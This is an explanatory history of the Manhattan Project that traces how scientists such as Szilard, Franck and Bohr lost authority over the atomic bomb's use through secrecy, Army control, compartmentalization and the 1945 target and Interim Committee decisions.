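# How the Manhattan Project's scientists lost their say over the use of the atomic bomb

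## What was the Manhattan Project, and who worked for whom?

The Manhattan Project was the programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 to the end of 1946. Its scientists exploded a test device in New Mexico in July 1945, and three weeks later American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

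The proposal for the bomb had come from physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably working on them. Gosling (2010), in the Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, treats Roosevelt's approval of uranium research that October as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. The work stayed small for two years. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Encyclopedia of the History of Science (2019), puts federal spending on fission between 1939 and 1941 at about $15 million; in 1944 the Army spent that much in six days. By 1945 some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb, including Szilard, wanted to influence what the government did with it, but they failed. What they were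 building and who gave them their orders help explain why.

### Fission and the two bomb materials

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons, whose number determines the chemical element, and neutrons, which add weight without changing the chemistry. In December 1938 the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. The pieces together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus because some of its mass has become energy.

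A splitting nucleus also throws out neutrons, usually two. If each of those splits another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Eighty doublings from a single nucleus give roughly a million billion billion fissions, about as many as there are nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. This is a chain reaction, and if nothing checks it, the material explodes. If each fission instead leads on average to exactly one more, the material gives off steady heat. A machine that keeps it in that state is a reactor, called a "pile" in the 1940s. Neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump before they hit anything, so a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

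Two materials can fuel an atomic bomb. One is uranium-235, a form of uranium with three fewer neutrons than the common uranium-238. It makes up only 0.7 per cent of the natural metal, and because the two forms are chemically identical, engineers had to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. The other is plutonium, an element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg's group discovered in February 1941. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium is chemically different from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract it.

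Nobody knew in 1942 which route would deliver a bomb first, and the project took both.

### Army, contractors and sites in 1944

At the top stood the President and the Top Policy Group, the small circle to which Roosevelt had reserved atomic policy from October 1941. The Department of Energy, in *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, names its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Below it a Military Policy Committee, with Bush in the chair and Conant as his alternate, settled plans for research, production and strategy. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, carried those plans out. (He became a major general before the war ended.)

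Groves had very wide responsibilities. The physicist Henry Smyth described them in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's August 1945 account of the project, which is online at Atomic Archive. Groves saw to raw materials, set production schedules, kept the bomb's design in step with them, arranged for the use of the bombs "when the time came", and maintained security. He therefore both prepared for the bomb's use and controlled who could talk to whom about it.

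Most of the people under him worked for universities and industrial firms under contract, not directly for the Army. From May 1943 the Army held the research contracts as well as the construction ones. A physicist in Chicago received a university salary, but the Army paid for the work and could redirect it. The chemical company DuPont, still sensitive about accusations of profiteering in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar over its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards.

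Four sites matter here.

The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago was a cover name for a laboratory working on plutonium. Its scientists had to prove that a chain reaction would work, design reactors to make plutonium, and find a way to extract it. On 2 December 1942 a team there started the first controlled chain reaction, with a power of half a watt, in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235.

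The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, which means they raised its share of uranium-235. By the end, three plants worked in sequence. The first raised the share from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, the second to 23 per cent and the third to about 84 per cent. Union Carbide ran the second plant and Tennessee Eastman ran the third.

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. DuPont built and ran three large reactors there beside the Columbia River, along with a remote-controlled chemical works to separate the plutonium from the fuel. Each ton of uranium yielded about 225 grams of plutonium.

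Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs themselves. Groves wanted the most secret work away from any big city.

The laboratories accounted for a small share of the project's spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion at the time, or $21.6 billion at 1996 prices. Oak Ridge took 63 per cent of it, Hanford 21 and Los Alamos 4, with a little under 4 per cent listed separately for research and development. The rounder figure of $2.2 billion covers spending to the end of 1946. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), converts it to $22 billion at 2008 prices. The two conversions are hard to reconcile, since prices rose between 1996 and 2008, and they are best read as orders of magnitude.

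In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses the Army's personnel records to give a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. Turnover was high, so he estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos had only about 2,500 employees at the end of the war.

Almost none of the half million knew what they were making. Each worker learned only what his or her own task required, a rule known as compartmentalization, which Groves called the very heart of security. The women who watched the dials at the Oak Ridge electromagnetic plant were steering streams of uranium ions without knowing it. Many workers found out from the radio on the day Hiroshima was bombed. Congress knew little more. According to the Congressional Research Service, its leaders in effect gave the War Department a blank cheque in February 1944 while remaining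 uninformed about the project.

### The people

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was the cabinet member responsible for the project. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for war research, and had made the case for a bomb to Roosevelt in person. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's closest colleague in this work and also advised Groves. Harry Truman, who had known as a senator that a very large secret project existed, became President when Roosevelt died in April 1945. James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, represented Truman in the atomic discussions that spring and became his Secretary of State in July.

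Four scientists ran large parts of the work. Arthur Compton directed the plutonium research from Chicago. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles in a magnetic field), developed the electromagnetic method of enrichment at Berkeley. Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré, led the team that built the first pile and later headed a division at Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. In 1945 the government asked these four for scientific advice on the use of the bomb.

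The best-known objectors were at Chicago and held no such rank. Leo Szilard had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to produce one, and he worked on the first reactors. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate in physics who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, chaired the committee that produced the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, drafted much of it.

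### Authority, advice and exit

People can have a say through authority (the power to make or block a decision), advice (the chance to be heard by those who decide), or exit (the power to withhold their work). Much confusion about 1945 comes from failing to distinguish these.

A cook who owns her restaurant decides what goes on the menu. If someone else owns it, he may ask her opinion, but he makes the decision. She can quit, which will worry him a good deal if nobody else can cook the dishes, but hardly at all if the recipes are written down and her assistant has learned them.

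In 1944 the President and the Top Policy Group had authority over the bomb, as did Groves within his remit. Two of the scientists, Bush and Conant, shared in that authority. Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer could advise. Scientists below them could write memoranda and hope that their superiors would pass them on.

Nearly everyone on the project could quit, and many did. Wellerstein found that construction at Hanford turned over about 20 per cent of its workforce every month, with three resignations for each dismissal. Those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, another job, bad working conditions or a move elsewhere. Their resignations had nothing to do with what the bomb was for, since a carpenter who did not know he was helping to build a bomb could not leave in protest against it. Only the few who knew the purpose could do that, and most of them were scientists.

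### Why Chicago had time for policy

By 1945 the Met Lab had done most of its work. DuPont had adopted the lab's reactor design early in 1943, and the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944. Once construction was under way, Gosling writes, the lab's research became "increasingly unimportant" to the race for the bomb, and its scientists served mainly as consultants to DuPont. They had resented the company for some time and had complained to Compton that their lab was becoming a DuPont subsidiary.

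They used the spare time to think about what would come next. In July 1944 a group at the Met Lab produced a "Prospectus on Nucleonics", which covered, among other things, the international control of atomic energy. More committees followed. Self-interest played some part, since the scientists wanted public money for peacetime nuclear research and an end to wartime secrecy, and they had reason to worry about both as their laboratory ran out of work. But the committees also considered whether to use the bomb on a city.

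The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another to make a critical mass. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos learned that this would not work with plutonium from a reactor, which contains the isotope plutonium-240 and so gives off stray neutrons. These neutrons would set off the reaction too early, and the bomb would fizzle. The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of shaped explosives, detonating simultaneously, squeezes a ball of plutonium to more than twice its normal density. Explosives engineers had almost no precedent for such precision. Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around the problem. The first plutonium arrived from Hanford in February 1945, and the test followed in July.

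Wellerstein thinks that pace left almost no room to discuss policy. Oppenheimer also discouraged such discussion, saying policy was a matter for the political authorities, though after the war his critics pointed out that he had not followed this rule himself. It is hard to tell how much of the silence at Los Alamos was due to the workload and how much to Oppenheimer.

The contrast left the Chicago scientists in a weak position, able only to give advice. They had time to object because the project no longer depended on them, but for the same reason a threat to stop work in 1945 would have done Groves little harm.

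### Dates, 1939 to 1946

Most of these dates are in Gosling's chronology.

- 2 August 1939: Einstein writes to Roosevelt about uranium and the possibility of a bomb.
- 9 October 1941: Roosevelt tells Bush to find out whether a bomb is possible and what it would cost.
- 17 September 1942: The Army puts Groves in charge of the project.
- 2 December 1942: Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.
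- 12 April 1945: Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes President.
- 31 May and 1 June 1945: The Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory body on atomic policy, discusses the use of the bomb.
- 11 June 1945: Franck's committee at the Met Lab completes its report.
- 16 July 1945: Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- 17 July 1945: Szilard dates the final version of his petition to the President.
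- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 1 August 1946: Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act.

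## When did the scientists give up authority over the bomb?

In the spring of 1939 a handful of physicists could decide who learned that a uranium chain reaction might be possible, and whether any government heard about it. Three years later the Chicago laboratory that was about to build the first reactor could not arrange for its own materials. The scientists had therefore lost their authority years before the organised protests against using the bomb, which came in 1945. Some of them had complained all along about who ran the work, and their complaints are a good record of how they lost authority.

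The scientists never had the kind of authority over the bomb that Roosevelt had. They had control by default, because they understood the physics and hardly anyone else was paying attention.

### The letter of 1939

Einstein asked Roosevelt for very little. In his letter of 2 August 1939, drafted by Szilard and reprinted in full in Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), he proposed "some permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions. Roosevelt could give the task to someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially. That person would keep government departments informed, see to the supply of uranium ore, and find money for the university laboratories, from private donors if necessary. Einstein did not ask for a government bomb programme or set any condition on what the government might do with a bomb if it got one.

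The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to the President on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the physicists got $6,000. In its first report, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the committee mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide.

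So far the scientists had given up only their monopoly on the knowledge, which they could have kept by not writing to the government. They had good reason to write, since several of them were refugees from fascism and they feared a German bomb far more than an American one.

The scientists also had the most bargaining power at this time, and some of them recognized it. In a letter to Compton, Szilard (1942) recalled that they had proposed a government corporation to develop the field. They would assign it their patents without payment, and in return they would have "adequate representation" inside it. The last version of the proposal went to Briggs and to Admiral Harold Bowen of the Navy in the summer of 1940, and nothing came of it. Of everything the physicists suggested in these years, this came closest to a share of authority. But Szilard wanted it for influence over how the money was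 spent, and he did not mention the use of the weapon.

### Secrecy starts with the physicists

The scientists themselves first proposed the secrecy that later kept them apart. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, when he was living in England. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented his work, the only way an inventor could restrict its use, and then persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked his colleagues at Columbia University to hold back their results. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

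By the middle of March the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, without which there could be no chain reaction. In the same week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris to propose that all physicists delay publication. Physicists would still send their papers to the journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would print nothing until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

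The pact to keep fission results secret nearly succeeded. Leading British physicists promised support, a competing team in Washington agreed to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, he needed publications to raise money, and he did not believe that two refugees loosely attached to Columbia could hold every laboratory to a pact. He also wrongly believed, from a news release, that the Americans had already published. In April 1939 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

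A year later the physicists tried again to keep fission research secret. Szilard asked the Briggs committee for help in April 1940. The government would do nothing itself, but Admiral Bowen suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a committee of the National Research Council to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. With France collapsing, the editors agreed. Within a few weeks his committee was screening all American work on fission and holding back whatever looked sensitive.

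This censorship probably mattered. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure quiet, but he kept it quiet when the head of the Columbia group asked him to. German scientists got the measurement wrong later that year, so they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

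The physicists gave up the freedom to publish and gained a lead over Germany in return. They could have refused, as Joliot had. For a few months they kept control of the secret themselves, because a committee of physicists decided who could read what.

The physicists had already accepted that some people should not see fission results, but the government, which paid for the work, soon began choosing who those people were. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a long memorandum of complaint, dates the ban on free discussion between uranium groups to the autumn of 1940. The first people excluded included Szilard and Fermi, who had begun the work. That November, government contracts with Columbia specified that the two men were to learn nothing about the centrifuge, a machine for separating uranium isotopes that the Navy was supporting at their own university.

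Officials had already dissolved one committee of scientists citing citizenship. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had assembled it in June 1940 to advise Briggs. It met only once, because officials feared that Congress might later object to spending money on advice from men who were not long-standing American citizens. Before disbanding, the members unanimously recommended spending about half a million dollars on a large chain-reaction experiment. One of them, the Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner, was so discouraged that he asked Briggs to release him from the uranium work and stayed away for about six months. Szilard called his absence "an incalculable loss".

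### The meeting of 9 October 1941

In the summer of 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb small enough to be practical could be built from separated uranium-235. Szilard claimed that Americans had missed this only because of the new secrecy. By his account, he and Fermi had the nuclear measurements and Urey knew about isotope separation, but they could not talk freely enough to combine what they knew. A few British physicists could. Szilard had a grievance, but his account of who was barred from talking to whom is specific enough to be credible.

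Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace on 9 October. The President told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further authorisation. From then on, according to the Department of Energy, broad policy on uranium belonged mainly to the Top Policy Group, in which Bush and Conant sat with three political and military leaders. Bush also took the uranium work away from the National Defense Research Committee, the scientific body that had been overseeing it, and put Urey, Lawrence and Compton in charge of the separate lines of research. None of the three sat in the Top Policy Group, and neither did anyone working directly on the chain reaction.

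The scientists did get the money they had lacked for two years. Compton's reviewing committee estimated in November that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million, and a week and a half after Pearl Harbor, Lawrence received $400,000 to continue work on his electromagnetic method. Szilard, who had many other complaints, conceded that funds were adequate from January 1942.

Nobody asked the scientists to agree to this step, and most did not know that the meeting had taken place. They could have protested only by resigning, just as the United States entered the war and with Germany apparently ahead. If any single date marks the end of the physicists' chance to share authority over the weapon, it is the date of this meeting. Bush and Conant did share that authority, but they were administrators whom the President had chosen, and no one in the laboratories had appointed them to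 speak for the rest.

### The Army takes over

Roosevelt approved full-scale production in June 1942, and the Army came in to build the plants. In July the Chicago scientists heard that they would work with an engineering firm, Stone & Webster, under the supervision of Army engineers. As far as Szilard could tell, somebody had made the choice over Compton's head. Almost all the scientists thought the firm could not do the job, and officials took four months to agree. In September a committee decided to build the experimental reactor in Tennessee rather than near Chicago, and the laboratory came close to "an open revolt".

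Groves took command the same month. He obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, whenever a lower one would not get him what he needed. According to the Department of Energy, the Top Policy Group retained broad policy authority. The Army's arrival therefore changed who ran the work more than who decided its purpose.

In this step the scientists gave up the choice of contractors and sites, and responsibility for design. Compton told Szilard in October that engineers would be responsible for designing the production reactors, while the physicists would supply ideas and data. In return, the scientists got construction on a scale no university could have managed.

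The scientists had more power to resist than they seem to have realised. A directive of September 1942 required the Met Lab to stop developing any cooling system that could not give usable amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. The favoured design used helium, but Wigner preferred water and kept working on it with the help of one engineer. By Szilard's account, the laboratory disobeyed the directive. Within months DuPont ran into the difficulties with helium that the physicists had predicted, and in February 1943 it adopted Wigner's design for the Hanford reactors. The scientists could still defy an order and succeed because they knew things that the Army and DuPont needed. They used this leverage to get a better reactor, but nothing in Szilard's grievances from these years suggests that anyone tried to bargain with it for a say in how the government would use the bomb.

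### Compartments, contracts and patents

Besides keeping secrets from spies, compartmentalization determined what kind of advice a scientist could give. The Chicago scientists talked of a "question-answer game", in which someone outside the laboratory asked them a narrow question and they answered without seeing the whole problem. If DuPont asked for a safe distance between reactors, the physicists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and said ten miles. Szilard wrote that if they had been planning the site themselves, they would have weighed safety against labour, materials and time, and given a very different figure. In 1941 officials asked a subcommittee that included Szilard and Fermi whether spontaneous fission would make a uranium-235 bomb hard to set off, but the members never saw the text of their own recommendation.

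The contracts gave more direct control, since whoever held them could redirect or stop the research. In 1943 Wigner's group was designing a reactor that used heavy water (water made with deuterium) and wanted an industrial partner. DuPont had no suitable staff to spare. A visiting committee recommended several other firms, but the group never got permission to approach them, and in August a new directive ended the design work. Szilard added that Fermi and Wigner did not regret this, because the effort was so badly organised by then. He also blamed the constant directives for James Franck's resignation as head of the Met Lab's chemistry division.

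The scientists also had no standing body that could put their collective opinion on record. Szilard believed that they were nearly unanimous on a surprising number of decisions. If they had recorded that opinion, he argued, the authorities would have had to follow it or take full responsibility for overruling it.

Patents were a third means of control, because a patent gives its owner a legal claim over who may use an invention and on what terms. A scientist who held one on the chain reaction would have had something to negotiate with. Bush wanted the government to own the patents on atomic research, and he got Roosevelt to approve a policy of acquiring them. Most of the scientists worked for government contractors and had little bargaining power. Szilard had some, because he had made his main inventions before the government paid him anything.

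He brought this up when Compton tried to get rid of him. Szilard's *Aide Memoir* (1942) records that on 26 October 1942 Compton told him his presence made the laboratory hard to organise and asked him to leave within 48 hours. Compton offered him a salary for loosely connected work at Columbia. Szilard replied that this would amount to a pension and that he would rather have a royalty on his inventions. Two days later Compton offered him a small group of his own at another Chicago institute, and Szilard turned down that "exile" as well. In the following weeks Szilard offered to assign the patents for whatever a small committee thought fair, keeping part of the money and giving the rest to a non-profit corporation. He explained that he would once have given the patents away, but only to a government corporation in which scientists had some influence, and no such corporation had been created.

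Groves had disliked Szilard from the start. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves regarded him "at best as troublesome and at worst as an enemy agent". Szilard's biographers report that in the autumn of 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but Stimson would not sign it. They also report that Szilard assigned his inventions to the government at the end of 1943 for about $15,000. He remained at the Met Lab, with little influence.

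All this did less harm to the bomb than Szilard thought. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge no better odds, but both worked. The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, credits Groves with understanding that the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many things the project needed. That is a fair defence of Groves as a manager, and it also explains why he could override the scientists without endangering the project once the factories were going up.

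### Bohr goes to the top

Bohr had better access to political leaders than any other scientist without an official post. He feared that a nuclear arms race would follow the war, and in 1944 he urged American and British leaders to raise the subject with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. He put the case to Roosevelt and Churchill in person. The physicist Nina Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that Roosevelt listened sympathetically but wanted to know what Churchill thought, and that Churchill angrily rejected the idea.

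That September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short aide-memoire. They refused to tell the world about the bomb as a step towards an international agreement. They agreed that when a bomb was ready "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

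Einstein heard of the failure and suggested that the physicists act on their own by informing leading scientists they knew in the key countries. Bohr thought they should respect wartime security, and the idea went no further. Szilard had tried to arrange this kind of understanding among physicists of several nations in 1939, but five years later it would have meant breaking the rules of governments at war.

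### Germany fades and the work goes on

The émigrés had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found that the German programme had made almost no progress. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, concluded that building the bomb was no longer justified and left in December. The project did not let him discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and his departure had no visible effect on the work.

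Very few scientists followed Rotblat in leaving the project. He said some stayed out of "simple curiosity" about whether the bomb would work. The physicist Richard Feynman said much later that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, also cites Rotblat's judgement that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

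Officials had their own reasons to finish the bomb. The project had consumed huge amounts of money and scarce materials, and Congress would want to know why. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, said there would be no investigation if the project succeeded, but Congress would investigate nothing else if it failed. Byrnes gave Roosevelt a similar warning in March 1945. Later that month Groves told the Under Secretary of War that backing away from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. According to the record that Byers quotes, they agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

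By then they had been considering Japan as a target for almost two years. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, with Bush and Conant present, discussed where to use the first bomb. Most favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific naval base. One general suggested Tokyo. The others preferred deep water, where the enemy would find the bomb harder to salvage if it failed to explode, and they thought the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud. Later that year the project chose the American B-29 as its bomber, an aircraft never meant for use in Europe. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

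The claim that Japan was "always" the target is too strong. The talk of May 1943 was speculative, with a bomb at least a year off, and a British Lancaster could have carried one over Germany. Groves recalled, long after the war, that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 about using the bomb on the Germans. On the other hand, the Military Policy Committee thought in August 1943 that a bomb might be ready by the autumn of 1944, in time for use against Germany, and Makhijani found no sign that anyone planned to use it there. The evidence fits an early assumption about Japan that gradually became a plan better than it fits a decision made in 1943.

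The scientists knew nothing about the targeting discussion in the 1943 minutes. When Makhijani showed the minutes to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, Bethe was amazed. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg also remembered it that way. Makhijani admits that nobody can say how many scientists would have left in 1943 had they known. Fear of Hitler might have kept nearly all of them at work anyway. But a wave of resignations in 1943 could still have delayed the bomb, and compartmentalization kept the scientists from learning the fact most likely to cause one.

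## Who decided to use the bomb, and what did the scientists advising them say?

The decision to use the atomic bomb on Japan was made in stages rather than at a single meeting. Between late April and late July 1945, a committee of officers and scientists picked target cities, a committee of civilians recommended dropping the bomb without warning, and Truman let the Army's plans go ahead. Scientists sat on both committees and had a good deal of influence over where and how the bomb would explode, but very little over whether to use it. When Stimson formally asked four of them for their opinion, they agreed with a recommendation his committee had already made.

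### Choosing the cities

Compartmentalization had kept almost every scientist out of discussions about targets, but by the spring of 1945 Groves needed a few of them to take part, because nobody else could tell the bomber crews how the explosion would behave. He set up the Target Committee on 27 April, and its members began with sixteen areas of Japan (Derry and Ramsey, 1945, *Target Committee Recommendations*). *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) recounts from declassified records that at their first meeting they noted Hiroshima as the largest untouched target not on the bomber command's priority list.

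The Target Committee held its second meeting on 10 and 11 May 1945 in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer presented the agenda (Target Committee, 1945). Eight of the twelve people at the opening session were scientists, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney. Penney's job included estimating how far from the burst people would die, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

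They began with the height at which the bomb should explode. The height that would damage the widest area depended on the bomb's power, which nobody knew yet. They worked with 5,000 or 15,000 tons of high explosive for the uranium bomb and 700 to 5,000 tons for the plutonium one. A burst 40 per cent too low would reduce the damaged area by a quarter, and so would a burst only 14 per cent too high. They therefore agreed to use conservative figures and set the fuses low.

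The physicist Joyce Stearns had looked for urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that the Air Force was unlikely to bomb before August. He found five: Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, Kokura with its arsenal, and the port of Niigata. The committee recommended the first four. Its members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan, and a first use "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. Kyoto had a million people and was an intellectual centre, so they thought its inhabitants would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". Hills near Hiroshima might focus the blast so that it destroyed a large fraction of the city.

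They also considered purely military targets, but agreed that any small one should lie inside a much larger area that the blast would damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted. In *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, the historian Sean Malloy traces the choice of cities to technical worries of this kind. He argues that early discussions in Washington had been about a military target, and that the assumption that it would be a city apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely from concerns about delivering the bomb and getting it to work. If he is right, the scientists there helped decide what kind of place the bomb would destroy while they thought they were solving an engineering problem.

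They were more willing to defer when a question looked political. They made no recommendation on bombing the Emperor's palace in Tokyo, saying that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy". They showed no similar reluctance about the cities, and even discussed a fire raid right after the explosion, while the city's firemen were helpless. They thought it better to wait a day, because of the radioactive cloud and so that aircraft could first photograph the damage the bomb alone had done.

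Late in May the committee's four best targets were Kokura, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto, with Kyoto at the top of the list after two weeks of expert argument. Stimson, the Secretary of War, did not need a technical reason to remove it, and he vetoed it because of its place in Japanese culture. Groves remembered Stimson telling him at once, "I don't want Kyoto bombed." Gosling recounts that Nagasaki replaced Kyoto on the list.

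General Marshall had broader doubts. On 29 May he warned John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, of the "opprobrium" that might follow from using such force without enough thought. In Burr's summary, the historian Barton Bernstein sees Marshall and Stimson as caught between an older morality that opposed killing civilians on purpose and a newer one that came close to accepting total war. Neither used his position to take cities off the target list altogether.

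### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May with Truman's approval, so named because it would last only until Congress created a permanent body. He chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as alternate. James Byrnes represented the President, Ralph Bard the Navy and William Clayton the State Department. The other three members were Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, a physicist and the brother of Arthur Compton. All three had made their careers in science or engineering and by then ran large institutions.

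The committee's official task was to study wartime controls and publicity, and to recommend arrangements for postwar research, development and legislation. As quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this brief contains nothing about whether or how to use the bomb. Gosling nevertheless says the committee was charged with recommending the proper use of atomic weapons in wartime, and it did make such a recommendation. The subject probably came up because the members could hardly plan how to announce the weapon without discussing what the Army would do with it.

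Groves later wrote, more bluntly, that the Interim Committee existed less to give advice than to assure the public and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He had an interest in playing down the civilians' role, since he had run the project and its bombing plans himself. But the timing gives his remark some support, because the Target Committee had chosen its cities three weeks before the Interim Committee held its main discussion of the bomb's use.

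### 31 May and 1 June

The committee met eight times between 9 May and 19 July, according to the list of its notes in the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*. The important meeting on the use of the bomb was on 31 May. The four members of the Scientific Panel (Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) attended, and Marshall represented the Army.

Much of the talk was about the world after the war. Lawrence wanted a large stockpile of bombs and material. Oppenheimer favoured a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and Marshall suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. (The museum dates these remarks to 9 May, but Gosling dates the discussion of free exchange to 31 May, when the Panel was present.) Most of those present preferred to protect the American monopoly for the time being, though they conceded that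 it could not last.

The members wanted a target that would produce the "greatest psychological effect". According to the notes, which Burr quotes, they agreed that the best choice was "a vital war plant" with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They could call such a target military, but bombing it would also kill the workers' families. Bernstein regards the wording as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

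The only discussion of a harmless use that day took place over lunch. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender. His companions objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the aircraft, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. According to Gosling, these reasons "and others" convinced the group. The official notes show a break from 1.15 to 2.15, so the conversation probably lasted an hour at most. Nobody had prepared a paper on how such a demonstration might work, although the physicists best able to write one were at the lunch.

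On the same day that it consulted four trusted scientists, the committee also took up the problem of "undesirable scientists". Groves very likely had Szilard in mind, among others, since he had been trying to get rid of him for years. On 4 July Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, looking for evidence against Szilard. Their exchange, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (1945), cannot have helped Groves much. Lindemann recalled that before the war Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to lend themselves to any lethal use of chain reactions. He also remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness".

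The next day the committee heard from four industrialists, from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. Their testimony strengthened the members' belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in the plants needed to make bombs. The committee then agreed that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision", but recommended that the Army use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning.

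Stimson reported this to Truman on 6 June. They also discussed what they might get from Moscow in return for a share in atomic matters, such as settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. At the end Stimson told Truman he worried that bombing whole cities would damage America's reputation and leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb.

### Why there was a Scientific Panel

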